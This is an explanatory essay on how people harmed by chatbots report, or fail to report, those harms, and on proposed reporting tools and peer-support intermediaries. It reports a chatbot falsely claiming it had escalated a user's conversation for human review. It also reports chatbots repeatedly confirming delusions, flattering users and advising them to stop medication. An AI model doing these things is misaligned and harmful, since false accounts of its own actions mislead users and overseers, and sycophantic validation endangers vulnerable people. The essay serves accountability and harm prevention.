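# Reaching Users Who Avoid Official Channels When Reporting AI Safety Incidents

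## How a harmful AI interaction becomes a report, and where it gets lost

AI incident reporting collects accounts of harm from AI systems so that developers can fix their products and public authorities can see patterns. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had similar systems. For AI, a large part of the difficulty is that many ordinary users who are harmed never tell the developer or a regulator. They tell a friend, strangers on Reddit, a journalist, a lawyer or nobody, so those who could act on the harm learn of it late or not at all.

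Allan Brooks tried to report his experience to ChatGPT's developer. In May 2025 Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. Over the next three weeks he spent some 300 hours talking to the chatbot and came to believe he had discovered a new mathematics that could break the encryption behind global payments. He had doubts throughout. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT told him the discovery was real. He stopped believing it when he described it to Google's Gemini, which had not seen the earlier conversation and rated the chance that it was true as close to zero.

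Brooks then asked ChatGPT itself to alert its maker, OpenAI. His lawyers quote the exchange in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and, when Brooks demanded proof, that the session was already "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Neither claim was true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later studied the whole transcript, found the replies so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained this ability since he left. The company told him it had not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

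Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support desk, described the psychological damage and offered the transcripts. It took several emails to get past automated replies to a person, who acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler, who read the correspondence, told Nolan that most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, with advice about personalization settings, and that support did not pass the case to the company's Trust and Safety team. OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress, but it did not address how the support desk had handled the report.

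The story got out through a comment on Reddit. Times reporters saw it and contacted Brooks, and OpenAI then answered questions about excerpts from the transcript. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that Brooks helped found a peer support group, now part of the Human Line Project, and sued OpenAI in November 2025. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes his suit in a group of similar ones against the company. He was still waiting for news of the suit when The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* appeared in 2026.

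Brooks was close to an ideal reporter. He was an adult, spoke fluent English, contacted strangers for a living, had kept every word of the conversation, and wrote more than once. One case cannot show how often reports fail, and much of the detail comes from a plaintiff's filing. Still, if his report got stuck, a less determined person's seems unlikely to get through.

### Where a report can go

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harmed someone or came close to doing so. Experts disagree somewhat about which borderline cases count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers contribute to, accepts "alleged" harms and near harms, so an entry does not mean that anyone was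 found to be at fault. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a news-based monitor that lists events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as "hazards".

An official channel is a way to report harm that the developer or a public authority runs. An informal channel is anywhere else that someone describes a harm, such as social media, a support group, the press, or a conversation with a friend. Brooks used both. He also used the chat window, which fits neither category because he mistakenly thought it was a way to reach OpenAI.

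These are the main official routes open to a ChatGPT user at present, and users of other chatbots in the United States have the same public ones:

- Buttons in the product. On OpenAI's instructions, the user taps the thumbs-down under a message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. Shared conversations, custom versions of ChatGPT and advertisements have report buttons of their own.
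- The developer's web form and support address. The form is for content that may violate OpenAI's terms of use or the law.
- Consumer regulators. In the United States this means above all the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2025 a woman complained to it that ChatGPT had told her son, during a "delusional breakdown", to stop taking his medication, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.
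- State attorneys general, most of whom take complaints from consumers and can go to court over them. Eight of them sued OpenAI in a single day in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe.
- In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Under California Legislature's *CA SB53*, a law on the most advanced AI models, it must run a mechanism through which any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident".

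Legal duties to report fall mostly on developers, and users have no comparable duty. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and California gives large developers 15 days to do so.

The list is longer than most users would guess, but less useful than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the definition of a critical safety incident under California's mechanism as death or injury that follows from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Nothing that happened to Brooks comes close to meeting this definition. According to the wording that CounselStack reproduces, the person filing must also state why the event qualifies, which is a lawyer's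 task.

The thumbs-down button attaches a complaint to one message, but Brooks's harm built up over more than 5,000 exchanges, many of them harmless when read alone. A user in his position could pick a message at random and explain the rest in the comment box, though OpenAI doesn't suggest this on its page.

Reports also tend to stay with the channel that first receives them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a project to build a common form for reporting flaws in AI systems, began with a review of 12 existing forms and proposals. It found competing places to report and little sharing of reports between developers, even when the same flaw clearly affected several products. Chinese law addresses part of this. Wei and Heim note that it has required generative AI providers to give users a channel for reporting problems since August 2023. That requirement doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the reports.

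### The funnel

Researchers, journalists and officials who want to know how often AI harms people mostly turn to public databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters, all of which a harm must pass to enter such a database.

1. Detection. The harm happens and somebody is able to notice it. Brooks, for three weeks, was not.
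2. Attribution. Somebody recognises the AI system as a cause. After his delusion broke, Brooks worried that he had an undiagnosed mental illness. A man whom the Pulitzer Center calls Jim spent weeks wondering whether his psychotic episode was a freak event with roots in his own troubled past, until a phone call with the Human Line Project's founder persuaded him otherwise.
3. Recording. A record comes into existence and survives. Brooks could export more than a million words. Someone who had switched off chat history would have had only memory to offer.
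4. Disclosure. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. Capture. The database picks the report up.
6. Scope. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Most victims do not write in to the databases that capture AI incidents. The OECD's monitor works from clusters of news articles, which software sorts into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but of the 5,866 it had received when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, about 40 each. Most of these people were passing on news articles they had read. In practice, then, a private harm has to make the news before these databases capture it. For example, the OECD's entry *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026) begins with a Californian woman's lawsuit. She alleges that ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions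 through months of stalking, and that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings. The entry includes the stalking and the warnings as background to the lawsuit.

Some arithmetic makes the effect of the funnel plain. The pass rates below are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Stage | Invented pass rate | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | (starting point) | 1,000 |
| Attribution to AI | 60% | 600 |
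| Recording | 50% | 300 |
| Disclosure | 5% | 15 |
| Capture | 20% | 3 |
| Scope | 100% | 3 |

Three harms in a thousand reach the database, although only the disclosure stage looks hopeless on its own. Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the final count, but some have more room to improve than others. If everybody attributed their harm correctly, the final count would rise only from 3 to 5. Perfect recording would raise it to 6, perfect capture to 15, and perfect disclosure to 60. No real stage will ever be perfect, and other invented numbers would change the order, but the calculation explains why so much of the argument about AI reporting is about disclosure, the step at which a person decides whether to tell anyone who will act.

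The multiplication also distorts the picture of who gets hurt. Suppose one group of victims is half as likely as another to pass each of the four filters from attribution to capture. The twofold gap compounds at each filter, so the database would hold 16 cases from the favoured group for every one from the other, even if both had suffered equally. Mengesha and colleagues expect this kind of distortion. The harms most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and they happen to vocal, well-resourced people whose stories run in English. Slow or diffuse harms to people far from any newsroom are the least likely. Brooks's case belongs near the top of that scale, except that his harm developed slowly.

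Two figures from the Brooks period hint at how far the invented rates are from reality. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of mania or psychosis, which is about 560,000 of 800 million users. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the FTC had received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia. Dividing one number by the other would not give the reporting rate, meaning the share of harmed people who produce a report, because the chatbot may not have caused a user's symptoms and the FTC is only one of several places to complain. Even so, if the chatbot had harmed only one in a thousand of those people, that would be 560 people in a single week.

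The funnel leaves out one loss, which Brooks's case illustrates best. His emails passed detection, attribution, recording and disclosure. They reached the developer, and a person there agreed that something had gone badly wrong. The process failed at triage, the sorting of incoming reports by urgency and credibility, and then at the handover to people who could change the product. A public database cannot show this kind of failure, because the developer did receive the reports. For a developer, the funnel therefore needs at least one more filter at the end, and widening the earlier filters only sends more reports to that last one.

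### Five kinds of silent user

People whose harmful AI interactions never become reports are in quite different situations, so a remedy that helps some will do nothing for others. Outsiders can't see these differences, because every missing report looks the same to them.

Some users do not see the harm as something to report. While Brooks was struggling to reach OpenAI, a man in upstate New York who goes by James was hiding from it. He believed ChatGPT was conscious, and he spent $900 on equipment to free it before the company could find out and shut it down. He told NPR that he understood what had happened to him only when he was a few paragraphs into the Times story about Brooks. Another user, Nicholls, spent six months building a therapy chatbot on ChatGPT's encouragement and then saw Brooks in a television segment, according to CBS News. A report button would not have helped either man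 during those months, because neither knew he had anything to report.

Others know that something went wrong but don't know where to report it. Brooks was in this group while he believed the chatbot's claims that it had filed a report. Many other users may have been in the same position, since it is natural to ask a conversational product to pass on a complaint.

Other users tried to report an incident and gave up. The known cases are misleading because they involve people who did not stay silent. Paul Hebert, who founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective, alleges in a May 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI never responded to four suicide notifications sent in 2025, Tech Observer reports. Anyone who sent one email, got an automated reply and let the matter drop appears only in the company's support records, which makes this group hard to count but unusually easy for the developer to find.

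Other people are afraid or ashamed. Brooks talked to NPR about shame and embarrassment, and James gave only his middle name because he feared repercussions at work. Both men still told their stories to national media, so the people who feel the most fear or shame are presumably still unknown.

The last group would report but cannot, or cannot as easily as others, because of their age, their language or the fact that the account belongs to someone else. The stalked woman in California, who sued as Jane Doe, could not use the report button because it sits under messages in her former partner's ChatGPT account. She filed a notice of abuse instead. She says that OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing to restrict him, Bloomberg Government reports. Parents are often in a similar position, reporting a conversation they have seen only in part. When a 16-year-old boy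 killed himself in 2025 after months of using ChatGPT for hours a day, his family had to bring the case.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Brooks, who was ashamed throughout, at first saw nothing to report, then mistook the chat for a reporting channel, then wrote to support and got the kind of replies that make others give up.

Whistleblowing by employees of AI companies is also called "reporting", but it is a separate matter. A whistleblower reveals inside information and risks their job by doing so. The law has begun to address that risk. California's act, as ZwillGen summarises it, bars frontier developers from adopting rules that stop covered employees from disclosing certain dangers. A user usually has no secret information except their own conversation, and no job at the company to lose. Their risk is that the conversation will be exposed to an employer, their family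 or the public, and a rule against workplace retaliation does not help with that. Wei and Heim exclude whistleblowing from their study of incident reporting.

### Three views of what to do

People who want these harms to come to light disagree about where to intervene. Some think official channels are the right place for reports, and that more people would use them if they were easier to find, weren't built around single messages, and gave a response after submission. Others think the developer and the state are the wrong parties to ask, at least at the start, because frightened or ashamed people talk to those they already trust. They favor a trusted intermediary, a person or group outside both who takes accounts and passes them on with consent, as the Human Line Project has done with researchers and lawyers. A third group would look for harm instead of waiting for reports. Developers can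 search their own conversation records (log monitoring), and regulators or researchers can search public posts (social listening), which would also reach people like James who have no idea that anything is wrong.

The three can be combined, but money and attention are limited, and which one deserves the most depends on four questions. The first is which channels harmed people use. If a good share already write to the developer, there is a strong case for better forms and better-staffed support desks. The second is why the rest stay away. People put off by the effort need a shorter form, while people who feel ashamed may need someone different to report to. The third is whether anonymity, independence from the company and a real reply bring in people who would otherwise say nothing, or only make reporting more pleasant for those who would have reported anyway. The fourth is how much anyone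 can conclude from the few reports that do arrive. If a handful is enough to reveal a dangerous product, the missing reports matter much less.

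## First view: make official reporting easier

Supporters of better official channels can point out that many users already complain about AI elsewhere. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and posts about the new version filled Twitter. The new version flattered people, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji et al., 2026) uses the episode to show that users notice problems a developer's own tests miss. The episode also suggests that many people will describe a bad experience when doing so takes half a minute and they know where to go.

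Users who avoid official channels mostly don't know where to send an official report, and many experts don't either. While preparing a common form for reporting flaws, *FLARE-AI* found that many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, or couldn't tell which route covered which problem. Developers often keep two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Some researchers brought the team flaws that affected several companies' models and asked where to send them, and the answer was often several different forms. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a conscientious reporter could need a day or more to notify a dozen organisations.

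Public authorities' reporting forms are no easier to find. Under the Texas Government Code's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026), the state's attorney general must run a web page for complaints about AI. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*, these complaints go on the privacy form, along with data breaches. California's portal for critical safety incidents is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Someone whose sister has stopped her medication on a chatbot's advice is unlikely to look under privacy or cybersecurity.

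This is a strong argument, and it is easy to act on because nobody has to feel differently about AI companies. Its weak point is that posting on Twitter is not only easy but also brings replies, sympathy and an audience, which even a short form can't offer. We can't tell from the April complaints which of these advantages got people to speak up, and many of the posts were jokes that took no effort to share.

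### One form for every developer

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), released on 1 July 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to fix official reporting channels. A flaw is any condition or behavior that lets a system break a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed, so the category is broader than incidents. The team reviewed 12 existing forms and found five recurring problems.

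1. Reporters can't find the channels, or can't tell what will happen to a report after they send it.
2. Each channel accepts different things. Google, for example, defines four kinds of attack through prompts, takes three of them in its reward program for security researchers, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.
3. The forms collect inconsistent information. One run by MITRE, a nonprofit that tracks security problems, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has 7. Most of them still collect only the name of the model, when a developer also needs the version and whether the person used the website or another company's product.
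4. Recipients rarely pass reports on.
5. Few of the forms give any guidance about material that is illegal to possess.

FLARE-AI's form starts with yes/no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. The first two answers determine the report's type (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and which questions appear later. If the form had existed in 2025, Brooks would have answered yes to the first question and presumably no to the others, and would have seen no questions about attackers.

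FLARE-AI's form has six compulsory fields, which cover basics such as the system, the kind of flaw, and what happened. Anyone willing to give more detail can fill in up to 30. OpenAI's security form has four compulsory fields and Anthropic's has five, so six isn't unusually few. FLARE-AI saves reporters from repeating themselves because one form replaces several.

Later parts of the form depend on earlier answers. Picking a system brings up links to its developer's policies, and picking psychological harm brings up a list of narrower kinds, such as harassment. Someone who doesn't know which model they were using can choose "unknown". Reporters rate severity once for individuals and once for society, because academics who saw an early version pointed out that a flattering chatbot can look like a minor problem in one conversation and a severe one across millions.

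At the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report and, if they wish, picks recipients from a list. The software preselects the developer, security coordinators and incident databases that seem relevant. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. The file follows a standard structure, so a recipient's software can sort it without anyone retyping it. This step would have mattered more to Brooks than a short form, because a copy sent to the AI Incident Database would have left a record outside OpenAI.

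If a user answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the form blocks the report and directs them to specialist authorities, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Such material can fall under strict liability, which makes possessing it a crime whatever the person's motive. A user who attached a generated image as evidence could therefore be breaking the law, and so could the organisation that received it. Child-safety experts had suggested also accepting a stripped-down report that names the model and contains no prompts or images. The published design is more cautious and blocks these reports too, so the developer won't learn through FLARE-AI that its image generator has this fault.

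### Where the reports go

Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that, at launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the others, the demonstration version produced a file and a list of places where the reporter could send it.

One connection has a clear process behind it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (July 2026) reports that FLARE-AI is linked to VINCE, the platform where the university's CERT Coordination Center handles software vulnerabilities. Specialists there review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also give a flaw one of the public ID numbers that the security industry uses to track bugs. VINCE is a good place to send a trick that makes several chatbots leak personal data, but it is harder to see what a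 vulnerability team would do with an account of a three-week delusion.

The team doesn't appear to have announced full delivery since then. It has also described FLARE-AI as a coordination tool, so the tool doesn't prepare reports in the format any particular regulator requires.

### From single complaints to patterns

Even if Brooks's report had reached the right desk, someone there would have had to decide whether it was a freak event. One way to tell is aggregated individual reporting, which means collecting many people's reports about one AI system and acting on the patterns among them. Dai and colleagues define it by three entities: the evaluated system, which is the AI product the reports are about; the affected population, which is everyone who may report on it; and the mechanism administrator, which is the organisation that collects the reports and decides what to do with them.

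It also has three components. People report specific experiences with the system, the administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain results lead the administrator to act.

That last component is what an ordinary complaints office lacks. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it gets to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that grew out of patterns in those complaints, although academics who analysed them together found worrying trends. The American system for reporting side effects of vaccines works differently. Officials watch for a side effect that turns up more often than expected with a particular vaccine, and no single report has to prove anything. (The different rates at which different groups report complicate that comparison.)

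In a hypothetical reporting system for ChatGPT, users would submit a transcript with a note. If enough of them reported dangerous flattery from the newest model, OpenAI would return to the previous one and investigate why its tests had missed the problem.

This design suits harms that build up slowly much better than the thumbs-down button does. The affected population can include relatives and friends, and a report can cover weeks. Dai and colleagues give the example of a person reporting that a chatbot has spent two weeks calling their partner a "chosen one". The woman who sued as Jane Doe would also have had a place to report, even though her evidence was in her former partner's account.

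Much depends on who runs the mechanism.

| Administrator | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT | Knows when it changed the product, can gather more data, can fix the fault | May define the problem too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them private |
| A client organisation, such as a hospital that uses AI to write up appointments | Can change how its staff use the tool and press the supplier to improve it | Can't change the product itself |
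| An outsider, such as a regulator or nonprofit | Can bring legal or media pressure | Knows little beyond what the reports contain, and may run out of money |

Reporting projects run by outsiders have sometimes got results. Mozilla, a nonprofit, recruited volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for those videos and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Other outside projects have disappeared, including UberCheats, an extension for checking drivers' pay.

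A user who distrusts the developer therefore faces an awkward choice, because the administrator they would prefer to tell has the least power to fix the product. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

### A hotline and a database

Attorneys general are outsiders with the unusual power to go to court. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that all 50 states, perhaps through the National Association of Attorneys General, run a single website where the public can report experiences with AI. Frazier calls it a hotline. It would be separate from existing complaint lines, partly for speed and partly so that people remember it. Americans call 811 before they dig and 911 in an emergency, and each number gets them to the right people faster than a shared one would.

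The site would also invite good and neutral experiences. Frazier concedes that the people who write in may not represent the public, and hopes that broader questions would reduce the skew. Staff would check for fake submissions, and published summaries would leave out personal information.

For ordinary users this looks more promising than FLARE-AI, because state attorneys general already handle complaints about scams and refunds. Asking for praise as well as complaints seems riskier. It may give officials a fairer picture of AI, but a person in distress could mistake the site for a customer survey. Frazier also hopes the data will hold back hasty legislation, which may not reassure someone who already suspects officials side with the companies. A state can also meet a legal duty to accept AI complaints with a page that few people would find, as Texas has done.

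Congress is considering a more technical measure, H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced on 18 June 2026. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, reports that members of the FLARE-AI group consulted on the bill and that it would give the government a central role in tracking AI misbehavior.

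The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws. NIST would create a national flaw database or adapt an existing one, and work with industry, academics and civil society groups to agree on definitions and severity measures. For incidents, NIST would only bring experts together to consider a voluntary tracking process and assess whether one would be useful and worth the cost. It would have three years to report to Congress.

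A harmful behavior like the one Brooks encountered could count as a flaw under the bill, because the definition doesn't require malice or resulting harm. But the bill doesn't provide a complaints page for the public. The sponsors' announcement, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, describes a program for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models.

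The prospects for H.R. 9333 are uncertain. The House Science Committee approved a group of AI bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the package's sponsors said a combined bill might get a vote in December. It isn't clear whether the bill is part of that package.

### Protecting people who report in good faith

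Some people know where to report but hesitate because they fear legal trouble. To show that a chatbot's safeguards fail, a researcher usually has to defeat them, which may break the developer's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends that developers accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbor, a commitment that shields researchers who act in good faith. FLARE-AI's designers ran into the same worry. Their draft had a field labelled "Policy violations", which seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing, so they changed it to "Potential policy violations".

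The House text for H.R. 9333 contains no such protection. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defense bill that does include protected disclosures in its plan for AI incidents. But that draft covers the military's use of AI and leaves most details vague.

Few ordinary users risk a lawsuit by reporting, but some may worry about losing their accounts. They might be below the minimum age, or their transcript might show them persuading the chatbot to break its safety rules. A safe harbor for security researchers might not cover them. A developer could promise on the reporting form not to close an account because of what a report reveals, unless someone else is in danger.

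### Too many reports

Easier reporting may bring in more reports than anyone can read. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that projects like FLARE-AI have to handle a large number of issues, many of them not serious. Companies that pay researchers to find software bugs already have this problem, because AI has made bug reports very easy to write. Apple responded by capping how many reports a researcher could submit. An Italian startup called Bynario then found a serious flaw in Apple's macOS and couldn't report it, as The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes.

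One reply is to use the form itself to sort some reports, as FLARE-AI's opening questions do. Another is to automate triage. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 bug reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that assesses a typical report for about $2, where a senior engineer would spend 30 to 60 minutes. The system agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes, and a person still makes every final decision. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) reports that the bug-reporting platform HackenProof uses AI to triage 70% of its submissions with no human involvement.

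These results only partly carry over to reports from harmed users. There should be fewer harm reports, because nobody pays a bounty for them, but they are harder to check. Elastic can rerun an attack on a disposable computer, whereas nobody can rerun a man's three-week conversation with an AI now that he knows it was false. Errors also matter more. If Elastic's system disagreed with its engineers on 15% of those 1,390 reports, that would be about 200 cases. With harm reports, some of those cases could be emergencies.

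Sending one report to many recipients also adds to the load, because each of them has to read it unless they divide the work. Some defences against spam would drive away the people that easier reporting is meant to reach. HackerOne, another bug-reporting platform, now makes researchers verify their identity before they submit anything, which would be a poor rule for users who are ashamed of what happened to them. Longer forms would also cut the volume, but AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that filling in a long form was a pain point for almost all of its early contributors.

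Brooks's report needed none of this machinery, since it stalled after a person had already read it.

### Forms built by experts

Another objection is that the designers of these tools mostly consulted people who write or receive reports professionally. FLARE-AI's team took advice from 49 experts, including 14 academic researchers and 9 people who worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, safety groups, security coordinators, bug-reporting platforms and policy bodies. The list has no category for people harmed by a chatbot, and the participants who tested early versions on real cases were security researchers.

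The team did consider everyday users. When academics asked whether the form was for them or for experts, the designers chose both. They wrote plain labels with the technical term in brackets, and added definitions that appear when the cursor passes over a word.

These changes make the form easier to fill in, but they don't make people trust it. James, who hid his project from OpenAI because he feared the company would shut down a conscious being, would not have sent OpenAI a report through any form. He could have reported through FLARE-AI and left OpenAI off the list of recipients, but only if he had thought there was a harm to report. Chowdhury's other concern, that such schemes need credible and authoritative organisations behind them, also applies. The names MITRE and CERT reassure security professionals, but most other people have never heard of them.

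### What would vindicate this view

Nobody has published a comparison of how often people report AI harms with and without an easier form. The team behind FLARE-AI lists its effect on reporting rates as a subject for future research.

A developer with hundreds of millions of users could run the test in a few months. It would show a random half of them a prominent link for reporting harm, where the user or a relative could describe a whole conversation, and leave the other half with the thumbs-down menu. The developer would then compare the number of serious reports per million users in each group, after triage, counting only reports from people who had not told the developer or a regulator before.

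In the invented funnel from the previous section, increasing disclosure from 5% to 15% would raise the number of recorded harms from 3 in a thousand to 9. If a better link had that large an effect, and the extra reports came from badly hurt people as well as annoyed ones, the missing reports would be largely a design problem. If the extra reports were nearly all trivial, or if people who had seen the link still took their worst experiences to Reddit, something other than the effort of reporting would be keeping them away from official channels.

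## Second view: work through people whom users already trust

Supporters of trusted intermediaries think that who receives a report matters more than the reporting form. A man who writes to OpenAI about a delusion is confiding in the company he blames for it. The company controls his account, has his conversations, and may later want to argue that he was ill before he opened the app. A regulator has no such stake, but a frightened person may see it as one more institution with power over him. Someone who has been through the same thing can't close his account or dispute his claim, and doesn't need the strange parts of his story explained.

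The best argument for this view is that trusted intermediaries help users recognize harm, more than they make reporting it comfortable. James had nothing to report until he read about Brooks. The Pulitzer Center reports that Jim had recovered when he came across an article about the Human Line Project while scrolling through headlines. In the invented funnel, an intermediary that spreads such stories can raise both the attribution and disclosure rates. If attribution rose from 60% to 80% and disclosure from 5% to 15%, 12 in every thousand harms would reach the database, compared with 9 if only disclosure improved.

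Some people already take these harms to professionals. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched patient records and found 28 people whose use of a chatbot had worsened a psychotic state, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). About 61% of them had never had psychotic symptoms before. Somebody had mentioned the chatbot to a clinician in each case, and the information then sat in the notes until a researcher went looking. (A psychiatric patient doesn't always choose to be there, so this is weaker evidence of trust than it first seems.)

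Lawyers hear other stories. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who came to believe he was Jesus, sued OpenAI in July 2026. International Business Times Australia's *Man Sues OpenAI After Claiming ChatGPT Fueled Belief He Was Jesus* reports that he had needed six months to work up the resolve to read his chat logs. A lawyer can wait that long, keep what a client says confidential, and later force a company to hand over records. But lawyers need a case they might win, which rules out most people whose harm was real but modest.

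### The Human Line Project

The fullest example of outreach to harmed chatbot users began with Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec. In spring 2025 his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital under a court order. Brisson wrote to professors, lawyers, journalists and governments. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT gli diceva che non era pazzo*, nearly all of them replied that the problem was real and would get worse, but that regulating it would take decades and incontrovertible proof.

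So he went looking for proof on Reddit, where people were already describing similar experiences. In the first week he sent private messages to about 25 of them, he told NPR. About ten replied, and six of them described a death or a hospitalisation. Futurism, a technology news site that covered the project in July 2025, reported instead that six of the first eight responses to his web form involved suicide or hospitalisation.

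Forty percent is a very good response rate for an unsolicited message about the worst weeks of someone's life, but everyone Brisson wrote to had already posted in public. His messages turned accounts from an informal channel into records that somebody could count, though they couldn't reach people who had told nobody.

The counts came from the web form. Its version for relatives and friends has 13 questions, which cover the person's age and country, the chatbot, whether the person said the AI was conscious or alive, how their behavior changed and whether they withdrew from others. A list of harms to tick follows, including hospitalisation, arrest, loss of a job, loss of a home, loss of child custody, divorce and death. Unlike FLARE-AI, which classifies flaws in systems, this form classifies things that happen to a family, and a frightened wife could fill it in without knowing what a model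 is. However, it has no question about which version of the product was involved, which a developer would want to know.

The early form accepted anonymous reports, according to Futurism. The later version for relatives begins with a name field, so anyone who gives their real name is making a confidential report, meaning the recipient knows who they are but doesn't tell others.

The early members moved to Discord, a platform for private online communities, when their Reddit group chat became unwieldy. At first it was easy to get in, and people still deep in a delusion joined, posted long AI-written messages about it, and argued with members who had recovered. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before letting them in, according to Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. Newcomers write an introduction, and reading everyone else's tends to persuade them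 that their story isn't unique. Families have their own channel, because a man whose wife left him for a spirit she believed was inside ChatGPT may not want to hear how wonderful such a delusion felt.

Members now hold video meetings four times a week, with about 20 people at each, and are online around the clock. The Hustle puts membership at about 400. The number of submitted accounts has also grown, from over 50 by July 2025 to nearly 250 by late that year. Futurism put the total at 350 by March 2026, and a May 2026 BBC report, reprinted by Hiru News, put it at 414 from 31 countries. Nobody has verified most of these accounts.

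The moderators also invited researchers and journalists to meet members who wanted to talk, which brought in more members. Chad Nicholls contacted Brooks after seeing him on television, and Brooks added him to the group. Journalists also acted as intermediaries themselves. Two Bloomberg reporters spoke to nearly twenty affected people in two months, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Chatbot Delusions*. Researchers later used the Bloomberg feature to recruit volunteers for a study of chat logs.

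An intermediary can also see incidents across companies, which no developer's own channel can do. Brisson told the news agency AFP that new cases kept emerging after OpenAI changed ChatGPT. The AFP report, carried by Daily Sabah, also describes a rise in cases involving Grok, xAI's chatbot.

### What the accounts revealed

Psychiatrists at King's College London analysed the form's responses from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 of the 237 responses, excluding duplicates, blanks and accounts with too little detail. The exclusions removed 42 of the 137 responses from people writing about themselves, but only 10 of the 100 from relatives, partners and friends.

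Pairs of raters with clinical experience read every account and found clear descriptions of delusions in 102. In 50 of those, the chatbot had endorsed the belief. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. The raters agreed only moderately about what was a delusion (kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which isn't surprising because the accounts were short and written from memory. The most common theme, in 47 of the 102, was a belief that the AI was conscious. The relatives' form asks directly about that belief and no other, which may partly explain why it came up most often.

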